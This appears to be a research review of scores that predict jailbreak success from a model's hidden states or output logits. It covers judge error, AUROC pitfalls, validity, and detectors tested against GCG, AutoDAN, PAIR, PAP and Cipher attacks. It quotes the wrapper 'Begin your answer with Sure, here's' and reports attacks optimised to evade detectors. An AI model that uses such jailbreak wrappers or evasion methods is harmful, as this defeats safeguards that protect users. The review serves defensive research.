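# Predicting Jailbreak Success from Hidden States and from Output Logits: Access and Valid Claims

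## What is predicted, and what each kind of score reads

Jailbreaking a language model means getting it to answer a harmful request that its developers trained it to refuse. An attacker usually keeps the request and wraps it in other text, such as a role-play scenario, an instruction about how to begin the answer, or a string of near-gibberish that a search program found to work. Many attempts fail, and researchers and companies that run models want to predict which will succeed. They have built two kinds of score for this, one computed from the model's internal activations and the other only from the probabilities the model assigns to its next words.

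Accuracy alone is not enough to compare scores based on hidden states with scores based on output logits, though people tend to compare them that way. Far fewer people can read a model's activations than its output, and an accuracy figure alone doesn't show what was predicted. A score can be very good at detecting harmful requests but useless for predicting whether the model will comply with them.

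### From a request to a label

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses the example request "Can you guide me to create a phishing website?" and mentions one of the simplest wrappers, the added line "Begin your answer with 'Sure, here's'". Suppose someone sends the request and this line together to a model.

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a template adds markers for the start and end of the user's turn. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position using the vectors at that position and earlier ones. The vector for one position after one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model common in this research, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers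 in each hidden state, so a 200-token prompt produces 6,400 hidden states.

At the last position, the model converts the final layer's hidden state into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 tokens for this model). The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by dividing exp(ℓᵢ), where ℓᵢ is the logit of token *i*, by the sum of exp(ℓⱼ) over the whole vocabulary. A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding picks the most likely one, while sampling picks at random, with a temperature setting that controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. The model appends the chosen token and repeats the computation until the response is complete. A judge then reads the response alongside the original request and labels the response harmful or not. The judge can be a person, but in most studies it is another language model or a classifier.

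A probe is a small classifier, or sometimes just a fixed direction, that turns a hidden state into a score. A common direction is the difference of means, the vector from the average hidden state of benign prompts to that of harmful prompts. Computing it requires no success labels. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, feed their probes the hidden state of the final prompt token. At that point the model has processed the entire prompt but has not generated any output.

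A logit summary reduces the model's output logits to one or a few numbers, such as the entropy (how widely the probability spreads over tokens) or the logit margin (the mean logit of listed compliance tokens minus that of listed refusal tokens). Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, compute the margin at the final prompt position and again before each token of the response.

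Probes and logit summaries can each be computed at the end of the prompt or during the response. Park and colleagues, for example, also project hidden states onto a direction while the model is generating. Any comparison therefore has to account for when each score is taken. Five tokens into a response, the model has often written "I can't help with" or "Sure, here's how", so a score taken there already reflects the opening of the answer, while a probe at the end of the prompt has to predict it. If the later score does better, the extra tokens may fully explain the difference.

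### Who can read what

| Access level | What is visible | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The response, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Every user; most outside evaluators |
| Top few log-probabilities | The 5 to 20 likeliest tokens at each generated position, with their log-probabilities | Users of some commercial APIs |
| Full logits | A score for every vocabulary token at each position | Anyone running an open-weight model; the developer or host of a closed one |
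| Hidden states | The vectors at every position and layer | The same people, with extra engineering |

The row for top log-probabilities is the least stable. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), a paper on watermarking, lists documented caps of 20 tokens for the OpenAI, Google Gemini and DeepSeek interfaces. Many services return no log-probabilities. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent a one-token request to every endpoint on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers' models. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, mostly for the top 20 tokens but sometimes for 8 or 5. Access has also been shrinking. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Gemini exposed log-probabilities at version 2.5 Pro but withdrew them from 3.0 Pro onward, and Anthropic's Claude never returned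 them. Gemini's documented cap of 20 is therefore a poor guide to access on its newer models.

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives log *p*ᵢ = ℓᵢ − *C*, where *C* is the same for every token at that position. The difference between the log-probabilities of "Sure" and "Sorry" therefore equals the difference between their logits, and a user who can see both log-probabilities can compute it without the logits. But when the model strongly favours one kind of answer, words from the other kind may well drop out of a top-20 list. Park and colleagues found such a list insufficient for their margin, which averages over many tokens. Computing it requires the full logits or a way to query chosen tokens individually.

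Anyone with the full logits generally runs the model and can therefore read its hidden states too, which weakens the usual argument that logit scores require less access. Logit scores still take less engineering work. Standard serving software can return log-probabilities after a configuration change, as *Echoes within the Reasoning* notes of one production system, whereas probes need instrumentation fitted to each model.

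Auditors use coarser categories of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (send queries, read outputs), grey-box access (some internals) and white-box access (activations, gradients, logits, the ability to fine-tune). Both this paper and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) report that companies often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access, and both place token probabilities and limited activations together in the grey-box level. So knowing that an evaluator had grey-box access is not enough to tell whether they could have run a probe.

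### Success belongs to a run, intent to a request

Chouldechova and colleagues write the response as *R* = *L*(*P*; φ), where *L* is the model, *P* is the prompt, and φ is all the settings (system prompt, temperature, decoding rule, length limit). A judge *J* then maps the response to 1 or 0, where 1 means the jailbreak succeeded. Success therefore depends on the model, the prompt, the settings, and the judge.

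Harmful intent is a property of the request, so a request for a phishing website has it whether the model answers, refuses or never receives the message. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) keep separate variables for intent, for the presence of a wrapper, and for success on a particular target model. The separation matters because they found scores that rank prompts well by intent but backwards by success.

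The same harmful requests can succeed far more often on one model than on another. Luo and colleagues gave the same 100 wrapped harmful requests to three open models and, using one judge throughout, counted 27 successes on Llama, 70 on Mistral and 10 on Qwen.

Decoding matters as much, and papers often give it little prominence. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a benchmark of 160 unwrapped prompts on which the safety-trained Llama 2 7B had a reported success rate of 0.31 with one response per prompt. They drew 50 responses per prompt at a high temperature, counted a prompt as successful if any response was judged successful, and got 0.83. Their judge was not identical to the original, though they expected the two to agree mostly. If a single response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries, the number that one published attack used, is 1 − 0.99³⁹²,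 or 98%. Predicting whether one greedy response will succeed is therefore different from predicting whether any of several hundred responses will.

Intent labels can also be unreliable. In the same benchmark, Chouldechova and colleagues found prompts labeled harmful that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts in its political category, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy; seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. The benchmark would count a detector as wrong for giving the dating-app prompts a low harmfulness score.

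### How far judges err

Measured error rates for jailbreak judges range from under 10% to about 50%, and much of the variation comes from which responses the researchers chose to test.

In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran six automated judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. JailbreakQR has 400 responses, including refusals. On this set, JADES, which splits the harmful request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each, matched the human label 92.3% of the time. StrongREJECT, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, reached 89.5%, and HarmBench's fine-tuned classifier reached 88.3%. JailMeter-Eva has 330 substantive responses and no refusals, and 73 of the responses are labelled "successful". On this set, the JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, had an accuracy of 85.5%, compared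 with 78% for a judge that always answered "failed". Its precision was 64.7%, so about one in three of the responses it judged successful was labelled a failure.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for judges. It compares the verdicts of four judges with human labels for 6,642 responses to several attacks on four open models. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges often did little better than guessing. HarmBench's classifier, for instance, had 45% accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unwrapped requests and 58% on those of a larger Gemma model. This is partly because annotators saw only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. This selection also means the study cannot estimate how many real successes judges miss. By the paper's counts, the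 annotators found 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful, or 22%, but the text gives 78% for that group, apparently because the two percentages were swapped. The result still bears directly on attack success rates, because those rates count flagged responses.

Some of the disagreement is about what success means. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, count a jailbreak as successful only if the harmful instructions are correct. They took 154 responses in which models had deliberately given a wrong answer instead of refusing, and five existing judging set-ups labelled between 57% and 96% of them successful jailbreaks. Their own method, which checks each step against web searches, still passed 42%. When they applied it to responses that four benchmarks had recorded as successes, it rejected between 22% and 51% in three of the benchmarks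 and none in the fourth. These rejections are disagreements between an automated method and older labels, and nobody verified each answer independently. The annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* were told to judge compliance and disregard whether the content would work, so phishing code that does not run can be a success under their rule but is a failure under Wu and colleagues' definition.

The September 2026 comparisons also disagree on which judge to use. Mu ranks JADES first, but on 262 responses from the same JailbreakQR set, Wu and colleagues measured 81.3% accuracy for JADES and 92.0% for StrongREJECT. They excluded responses labeled "partially successful", which Mu counted as successes, and ran the judges on a Gemini model, while Mu used a Qwen model. Knowing which judge was used is evidently not enough to know its error rate.

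In a small experiment by Luo and colleagues, the number of successes depended on the judge. On their 100 wrapped requests to Llama, one judge (Llama Guard 3) found 27 successes and another (Qwen3-14B with a rubric) found 14, all among those 27. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.61. The comparable figure across three judges was about 0.3, but the third judge was plainly defective, marking roughly 30% of word-for-word refusals as successes. Adding judges would not necessarily help, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which its four judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong.

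Judge errors are most harmful when they differ between models. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of true successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is then TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models whose true rate is 0.5 and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of successes and flags 16% of failures on the first model, against 90% and 30% on the second. A researcher would conclude that the first model is safer, when the difference comes only from how the judge responds to each model's style. A probe trained on such labels learns the judge's systematic errors along with the model's behavior.

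### Reading an AUROC

Most results in this field are reported as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half.

Suppose three successful attempts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three failed ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each success with each failure gives nine pairs. The success at 0.9 scores higher than all three failures, and the successes at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than two. The success therefore has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.78. An uninformative score gets 0.5 on average.

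Subtracting every value from 1 reverses the score. The successes become 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, and the failures become 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. The success now scores higher than the failure in only two of the nine pairs, for an AUROC of 0.22. The reversed score still contains all the information, and anyone who knew of the reversal beforehand could undo it, but undoing it only after seeing the labels is not prediction. Without that correction, a filter that blocks high scores would block mainly the attempts that were going to fail.

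When there are few successes, a single score can change the AUROC a lot. If the top-scoring success in the original example had scored 0.1 instead of 0.9, the AUROC would have dropped from 0.78 to 0.44.

AUROC also depends on which prompts count as failures. If we add three harmless prompts that score 0.1 to the original example and count them as failures because they produced nothing harmful, the score ranks the success above the failure in 16 of 18 pairs. The AUROC rises to 0.89, although the score is no better at telling which attacks work. In the extreme case, a score of 1 for every harmful request and 0 for every benign one has a perfect AUROC for intent, but its AUROC for success among harmful requests alone is exactly 0.5 because every pair is a tie. For this reason, Luo and colleagues report harmful-intent AUROC and outcome AUROC separately.

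Judge error limits the AUROC a score can reach by predicting true success. The judge above catches 90% of successes and flags 30% of failures. If the true success rate is one half and the judge's mistakes are otherwise random, a score that perfectly separated true successes from true failures would reach an AUROC of only 0.81 against the judge's labels. If the mistakes are not random, a score can exceed 0.81 by predicting them.

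### Construct validity and outcome validity

A measurement is valid to the extent that it measures what its users say it measures. Construct validity applies this idea to properties that nobody can observe directly, such as a model's tendency to refuse. Luo and colleagues use the term more narrowly, to mean whether a score correctly ranks prompts on the label it was trained on.

Two forms of evidence support construct validity. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same property agree. If a logit margin and a probe both track the tendency to refuse, for example, they should rise and fall together. Discriminant validity means that the score does not change when only other properties change, such as prompt length or wrapper style. Convergence alone is weak evidence, because two scores can agree when both are responding to the wrapper.

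Outcome validity is whether a score ranks prompts by actual jailbreak success, for a named model and judge. Testing it requires generating and labeling responses. A score can pass this test with poor construct validity, for instance if it detects the opening line of one wrapper that works well on that model. It will then probably fail on a different wrapper. Luo and colleagues add decision validity, which is whether a threshold chosen on one set of prompts keeps its error rates on another.

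Researchers commonly use a probe as the standard for judging an output-only score. A high correlation is convergent evidence, but its value depends on what the probe measures. If the probe is a difference-of-means direction from benign to harmful prompts, it was built without any labels for attack success. Agreement with it may support a claim about harmfulness or refusal, but a claim about which attacks succeed needs a test against labelled responses.

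## Two detectors that read only the first output probabilities

Two studies from 2025 tested ways to detect jailbreak attempts using only the probabilities a model assigns at the start of its response. These methods need no hidden states or second model, and they add little computation. Most of the models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the detection rates are out of date. The test data also limit what either study can show about jailbreak success, and that limit would apply equally to newer models.

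### Single-Pass Detection

After an ordinary prompt, a chat model usually gives nearly all the probability for its first token to one or two candidates. In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that successful attacks spread the probability over more tokens, which raises the entropy. They think this happens because an attack pushes the model to give an answer it normally wouldn't.

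At each of the first five positions of the response, their detector takes the 50 most likely tokens and computes −log *p* for each, where *p* is the token's softmax probability over the whole vocabulary. A token with probability 0.9 gives 0.11, and one with probability 0.001 gives 6.9. The result is a grid of 5 × 50 = 250 numbers. The grid shows how the probability is spread but not which tokens receive it, so it doesn't directly show whether the response begins with "Sure" or "Sorry".

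Despite its name, the method needs more than one pass over the prompt, because the model has to write four tokens before it can produce the fifth set of logits. Candogan and colleagues leave this step implicit, but they ran the models at temperature 0, which would mean greedy decoding. They also count a rival method that generates ten responses as ten passes, so by "pass" they evidently mean one run of the model. The four extra steps take little compute, but they make the later logits depend on the opening words of the answer.

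A support vector machine then classifies the 250 numbers as "attacked" or "benign". It compares them with stored training examples, and an example at distance *d* counts in proportion to exp(−γ*d*²), where γ is a constant, so near neighbours matter most. The attacks came from four methods:

- GCG searches for a suffix of near-gibberish.
- AutoDAN evolves readable role-play text with a genetic algorithm.
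- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly.
- PAP uses persuasion.

The benign prompts were general instructions and short factual questions.

On Llama 2 7B, the detector caught 99.75% of GCG attacks and every AutoDAN attack, and it wrongly flagged at most 0.25% of either kind of benign prompt. It did worse on Vicuna 13B, a less thoroughly aligned chat model, where detection rates ranged from 79% for PAIR to 99% for GCG and it wrongly flagged about 12% of benign prompts.

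These rates depend on training the detector on similar attacks. The table shows the share of successful attacks on Vicuna that the detector caught after training on only one attack method.

| Attack in the test | Trained on GCG | Trained on AutoDAN | Trained on PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 0% | 34% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 98.5% | 13% |
| PAIR | 5% | 0% | 83% |
| PAP | 36% | 3% | 84% |

All of these attacks produced harmful answers. If the detector had learned a general sign that a harmful answer was coming, training on GCG should have helped it catch at least some AutoDAN attacks, but it caught none. It seems to have learned what each family of attacks does to the probabilities.

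Unfamiliar benign prompts also caused false alarms. The Vicuna detector flagged 67.6% of harmless coding tasks, but only 8.6% after the researchers added 200 coding examples to its training data. The Llama 2 detector flagged only 0.2% without any such examples. When the researchers told Vicuna to begin its answers to benign prompts with "Sure, here is", false alarms fell from 11.8% to 0.5%, so the detector was not simply reacting to a compliant opening.

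For the GPT models, the researchers could get probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each position, so they used 25 positions instead of five. The detector caught 87% of attacks on GPT-3.5, 85% on GPT-4 and 91% on GPT-4o-mini, and falsely flagged roughly 10% to 13% of benign prompts. The GPT-4 test included only 40 attacks, and the detector caught 9 of the 15 GCG attacks and all 25 AutoDAN attacks. By the 25th token a model has usually written a sentence or more of its answer, so this version is closer to reading the response than to predicting it.

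Candogan and colleagues also replaced the probabilities with hidden states, keeping the rest of the set-up the same. On Llama 2, the results barely changed. On Vicuna, false alarms fell from about 12% to 0.25% or less and detection of PAIR attacks rose from 79% to 91%, but detection of PAP attacks fell from 84% to 64% in a test of only 25 prompts. Overall, hidden states were better at separating attacks from benign prompts only on Vicuna.

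### Free Jailbreak Detection

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, reduced the score to one number, the probability of the likeliest first token. Their method puts a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant." before the user's prompt, runs the model, and divides every logit by a temperature τ. The score is the largest probability after the softmax:

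max over *j* of exp(ℓⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(ℓₖ/τ)

If this falls below a threshold, the detector flags the prompt as a jailbreak.

Dividing the logits by τ never changes which token is most likely, but it can change which of two prompts has the higher score. In the paper's example, which uses a three-token vocabulary, one prompt's logits of 10, 9 and 1 give a top probability of 0.73, and another's logits of 10, 8 and 8 give 0.79. At τ = 2 these probabilities become 0.62 and 0.58, so the order reverses. The second prompt's top probability falls more because it has two runners-up that gain probability, while the first has one. The researchers chose τ for each model using training data.

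The full method reached AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.99 on six open models against AutoDAN and Cipher, an attack that puts the request in code. On GPT-3.5, it scored about 0.95 against attacks developed on other models. It scored only 0.73 against GCG on Vicuna 7B, where a simple check for improbable input text scored 0.99.

Most of the improvement came from the added instruction. Without it, AutoDAN attacks made the Vicuna models more confident than benign prompts did, and the AUROC was 0.17 on the 7B model and 0.05 on the 13B model. With it, the AUROC was 0.80 and 0.94. Chen and colleagues argue that the model can attend to the instruction when the prompt is benign, which raises its confidence, while a jailbreak draws attention away from the instruction. Their measurements of which input tokens influenced Vicuna 7B's output fit this explanation.

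The method adds almost no running time (396 seconds against 394 for ordinary generation in the paper's test), but it changes the prompt. The instruction affected answers enough to raise one model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 9.4% to 19.6%. An attack that worked with the original prompt might fail with the altered one, so anyone using this score to predict success would need to label responses to the altered prompt.

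An attacker who knows the detector and has the model's weights can also optimise against it. Chen and colleagues built such an attack for Vicuna 7B, and it lowered the detector's AUROC to 0.48. Candogan and colleagues tried to evade Single-Pass Detection by making GCG keep Llama 2's output probabilities close to those for benign prompts. They found no successful jailbreak within 500 steps, but this doesn't rule out such an attack.

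### The missing failures

Candogan and colleagues' data cannot test their claim that their method uses logits to "predict whether the output sentence will be harmful". They ran each attack, checked the response with Llama Guard, and kept only the attacks that worked. Every attack in the training and test sets therefore succeeded, and every other prompt was benign. The two groups differ in whether the request is harmful, whether it has a wrapper, and whether the answer is harmful, so a detector could do very well by picking up just one of these differences.

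Chen and colleagues claim only to detect jailbreak prompts, but their comparison has the same gap because their negative examples are all benign. They selected successful Cipher attacks by checking responses for refusal words, and they describe the transferred attacks as successful too. They left out one attack on Llama 2 because too few attempts had succeeded to give stable results. Any failed attempts that remained in the other attack sets would have counted as jailbreaks, so the reported AUROCs cannot show whether the score distinguishes successful attempts from failed ones.

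Some invented numbers show how much this can hide. Suppose two detectors score three benign prompts, two successful attacks and two failed ones.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| Successful attacks | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.9 |
| Failed attacks | 0.7, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.7 |
| AUROC, successful attacks against benign prompts | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| AUROC, successful attacks against failed ones | 0.5 | 1.0 |

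Detector A's successes outscore its failures in only two of four pairs. Without failed attacks in the test, the two detectors look equally good.

Detector A is fine for a filter that only has to block attacks, since blocking an attempt that would have failed does little harm. It can't help a safety team decide which attempts to examine first. Anyone estimating an attack success rate from its scores would also get too high a figure, because at a threshold of 0.5 it flags all four attacks, although only two succeed.

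It's hard to guess how the real detectors would score failed attacks. *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for studying chat models, reports that across a set of harmful requests, Llama 3 8B gave an average first-token probability of 0.95 to "I", the token that begins most of its refusals. Across harmless requests, the highest average for any token was 0.26, for "Here". Part of that gap arises because different harmless questions call for different first words, so the model may still be confident on each one. But if the model also gives "I" a high probability on failed attacks, Free Jailbreak Detection would score them much like benign prompts, and it might separate successes from failures rather well. That separation is less likely on Vicuna, where successful AutoDAN attacks could also produce very confident first tokens.

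Testing this would have taken little extra work, because Candogan and colleagues generated and judged the failed attacks before discarding them. They could have kept these attacks as a third group and reported a separate AUROC for successes against failures, ideally with the same wrappers in both groups.

### When the first token stands for the response

Even with failures in the data, a first-token score can predict success only if the opening of a response indicates how the rest will go. It often does when a model refuses a direct request. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examined answers to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. On Llama-3.1-8B, most refusals began with "I", while compliant answers almost never did and usually began with "The" or "To". On Qwen3-8B, "I" and "As" (from "As a language model") indicated refusal about as well.

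In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how well a response's opening identifies a refusal on seven models, including recent Qwen and Gemma releases. They compared the start of each greedy response with a list of known refusal phrases, and three automated judges voted on whether the full response was a refusal. The phrase list missed between 2.5% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 20% (Qwen2.5-7B) of refusals. Only 4.3% of the misses were responses that began by complying and refused later. Most of the others opened with deflection, pushback or refusal wording that wasn't on the list. The responses stopped at 128 tokens, so these figures exclude any later refusals.

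In the same study, a linear probe on the hidden state of the final prompt token predicted refusal with an AUROC of at least 0.99 on every model. However, about half of the test prompts were ones a model should answer, so much of that score may come from telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The same problem affects the results for the two detectors.

A proxy that catches most refusals can still be misleading for comparing models. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measures refusal on Llama-3.2-3B by the probability of the opening "I can't", which covers about 88% of refusals. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 200 examples and measured how often it refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones. Its score rose from 0.81 to 0.84 by the probability of "I can't", but fell from 0.85 to 0.80 when a judge read generated text. The drop amounts to only 11 of the 200 prompts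 judged, and the judge saw only 30 tokens of each response, but the two measures still changed in opposite directions after fine-tuning.

Wrappers make this problem worse because they can dictate how the response begins. One handwritten attack in the study by Chen and colleagues tells the model to start with villainous laughter, so the first token mostly shows that the model followed a formatting instruction.

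*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) measures how often the opening is uninformative in this way. Among pairs in which a model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak version, both responses began with the same word in 102 of 1,018 pairs on Llama-3.1-8B (10%) and 82 of 1,504 on Gemma-2-2B (5.5%). These cases were concentrated in a few attack methods, so the averages understate the problem for those methods and overstate it for the rest.

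Sampling weakens the link further. Howard and colleagues drew ten samples at temperature 2.0 for prompts that each model had refused under greedy decoding. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38% of these prompts got at least one coherent non-refusal. All of these checks concern refusal, but a response that doesn't refuse may still be evasive, wrong or harmless. Even a perfect refusal predictor would therefore count more successes than a judge that looks for harmful content.

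### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, so its first output token belongs to the reasoning. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) therefore inserted an empty thinking block and read the probabilities for the next token. On two reasoning models, a simple classifier used these probabilities to sort chats into refusals, greetings, thanks and ordinary conversation with 99.8% accuracy. But the labels came from the type of prompt, so every harmful request counted as a "refusal" even if the model answered it. The accuracy therefore does not show whether the classifier can distinguish refused requests from answered ones.

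A model's reasoning can change whether it refuses. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) sampled several chains of thought for each prompt and several answers for each chain. Answers varied much less once the chain was fixed, so the prompt alone often did not determine whether the model would refuse. For one request about identity theft, they gave a distilled DeepSeek model different opening sentences for its reasoning. The model nearly always complied when the reasoning began "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", but refused all 15 times when it began "Okay, so someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". Both sentences start with "Okay, so", so the identity of the first few tokens would not have distinguished them. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the decision tended to form more gradually over the chain.

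Using hidden states doesn't remove this difficulty. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict refusal and applied it at every position of the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Halfway through, the probe would have predicted refusal even when the model was about to comply. The researchers interpret the drop as suppression of an intention to refuse. But they trained the probe on refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary ones, so the high predictions before the drop may show only that the hidden states encoded the request's harmfulness.

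They also found that the model refused more often when they cut its reasoning short and made it answer at once. The first token after an empty thinking block is convenient to read, but it may therefore belong to a response that the model would not have given after reasoning.

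## Probes trained on success labels, and attacks they have not seen

A probe can learn what separates successful attacks from failed ones only if its training data contain both. Kirch and colleagues kept failed attacks in their data and trained probes directly on success labels, whereas the test data for the two logit detectors contained no failed attacks. Every prompt in Kirch and colleagues' data carries a harmful request, so distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones does not help a probe predict success.

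### Thirty-six versions of 300 requests

Kirch and colleagues applied 35 attack methods to each of 300 harmful requests. The methods include role-play personas, fake earlier conversations and text written in code. Counting the original requests, there are 36 versions of each, which gives the 10,800 attempts they report. They chart success rates for only 32 to 34 versions per model and don't explain the difference.

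They ran the prompts on five open models and labelled the responses with HarmBench's classifier. The attacks rarely worked on most models. On Llama-3.2-3B, the median attack worked 2% of the time and the best one 14%. On Ministral-8B, which had no explicit safety training, the median was 26% and the best was over 90%.

Each probe takes the hidden state of the final prompt token, averaged over all the model's layers. The researchers compared a linear probe (logistic regression), a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a small neural network with one hidden layer of eight units) and a small transformer. For each model, they balanced the data so that about half the attempts were successes, then split it randomly into 80% for training and 20% for testing. In a second experiment, they left one attack method out of training and tested the probe on that method.

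| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Accuracy on known attacks | Mean accuracy on held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 5.6% | 70–77% | 47–61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 86–88% | 55–62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.8% | 81–83% | 55–64% |
| Ministral-8B | 35.9% | 87–89% | 74–79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4% | 79–81% | 41–51% |

Each range covers the three kinds of probe. On known attacks, all three exceeded 80% accuracy on the two Llama models and Ministral, and reached at least 70% on Gemma and Qwen. The linear probe did at least as well as the MLP on every model, so these accuracies don't support Kirch and colleagues' argument that models encode the features behind jailbreak success non-linearly.

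Balancing the data makes the probes look more useful than they would be on the original mix of attempts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe caught 137 of 152 successes and wrongly flagged 23 of 138 failures. But 8% of all attempts on that model succeeded. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would include 80 successes and 920 failures. The probe would catch about 72 of the successes and wrongly flag about 153 of the failures, so roughly two out of three flagged attempts would be false alarms.

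The labels have weaknesses too. The researchers checked HarmBench's classifier by comparing its success rates with StrongREJECT's across sets of responses, and found a rank correlation of 0.82. Two judges can agree on rates while disagreeing about individual responses, which are what a probe learns from. One of the two judge prompts in the paper requires the response to be in English or easy for an English speaker to recognise. Some of the attacks ask the model to answer in base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. Unless someone decoded those answers first, the judge may well have marked harmful ones as failed attacks, and a probe could then predict the label just by detecting the instruction to use base64.

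### Familiar requests and familiar attacks

Kirch and colleagues split the prompts at random and do not describe keeping all versions of a request in the same set, so the same request must very often appear in both the training and test sets. Llama-3.2-3B has the smallest balanced set, with about 985 prompts, or roughly three per request. If those are spread evenly, more than nine in ten test prompts share their request with at least one training prompt. For Ministral, which has about 19 prompts per request, practically all test prompts do.

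This matters because models answer some requests much more readily than others. A probe that recognises a request from training can predict success from how often that request succeeded there, but it cannot do this for a new request. The accuracies on known attacks are therefore probably too high as estimates for new requests, and measuring the difference would require repeating the test with whole requests held out. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) includes a test of this kind and reports that its detector still works well on unfamiliar requests. However, that detector looks for jailbreak attempts, which may be easier to recognise in new requests than successes are.

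The random split also puts every attack method in both sets, as the researchers intended. Suppose one attack succeeds on 80 of 100 requests and another on 20 of 100. Predicting success for every prompt with the first attack and failure for every prompt with the second would be right 80% of the time, without distinguishing which requests succeed under either attack. The success rates of real attacks on Ministral differ at least this much, but Kirch and colleagues compare their probes with random guessing, not with predictions based on each attack's success rate.

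Other studies have found probes that rely on shortcuts of this sort. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.93, but it also separated two collections of harmless text with an AUROC of 0.79. A second probe, on an earlier layer, was better at telling the two harmless collections apart (0.87) than at detecting harm (0.64). *False Sense of Security* (2025) describes probes for malicious input that had learned instruction formats and trigger words. In one set-up, accuracy fell from at least 99% on the original test sets to between 18% and 37% on versions cleaned to control for these patterns.

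Better-matched training data can help. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studies probes that detect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model processes. The probes' median AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.87 when the researchers compared each attacked conversation with a matching clean one. Probes trained on matched examples stayed at 0.98, at least in applications included in their training data.

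### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to check how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising. Hewitt and Liang studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For their control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. Because the tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

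A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP could have got most of its accuracy by memorising words, so its score on real tags is much weaker evidence than the linear probe's that the hidden states encode parts of speech.

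Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer and then use it to guess the tag.

They found that shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. By that standard, the eight-unit MLP that Kirch and colleagues used is a sensible size. But on Llama-3.2-3B, even their linear probe has 3,072 weights and fewer than 800 training prompts, so it could generally fit any set of labels on those prompts, including random ones.

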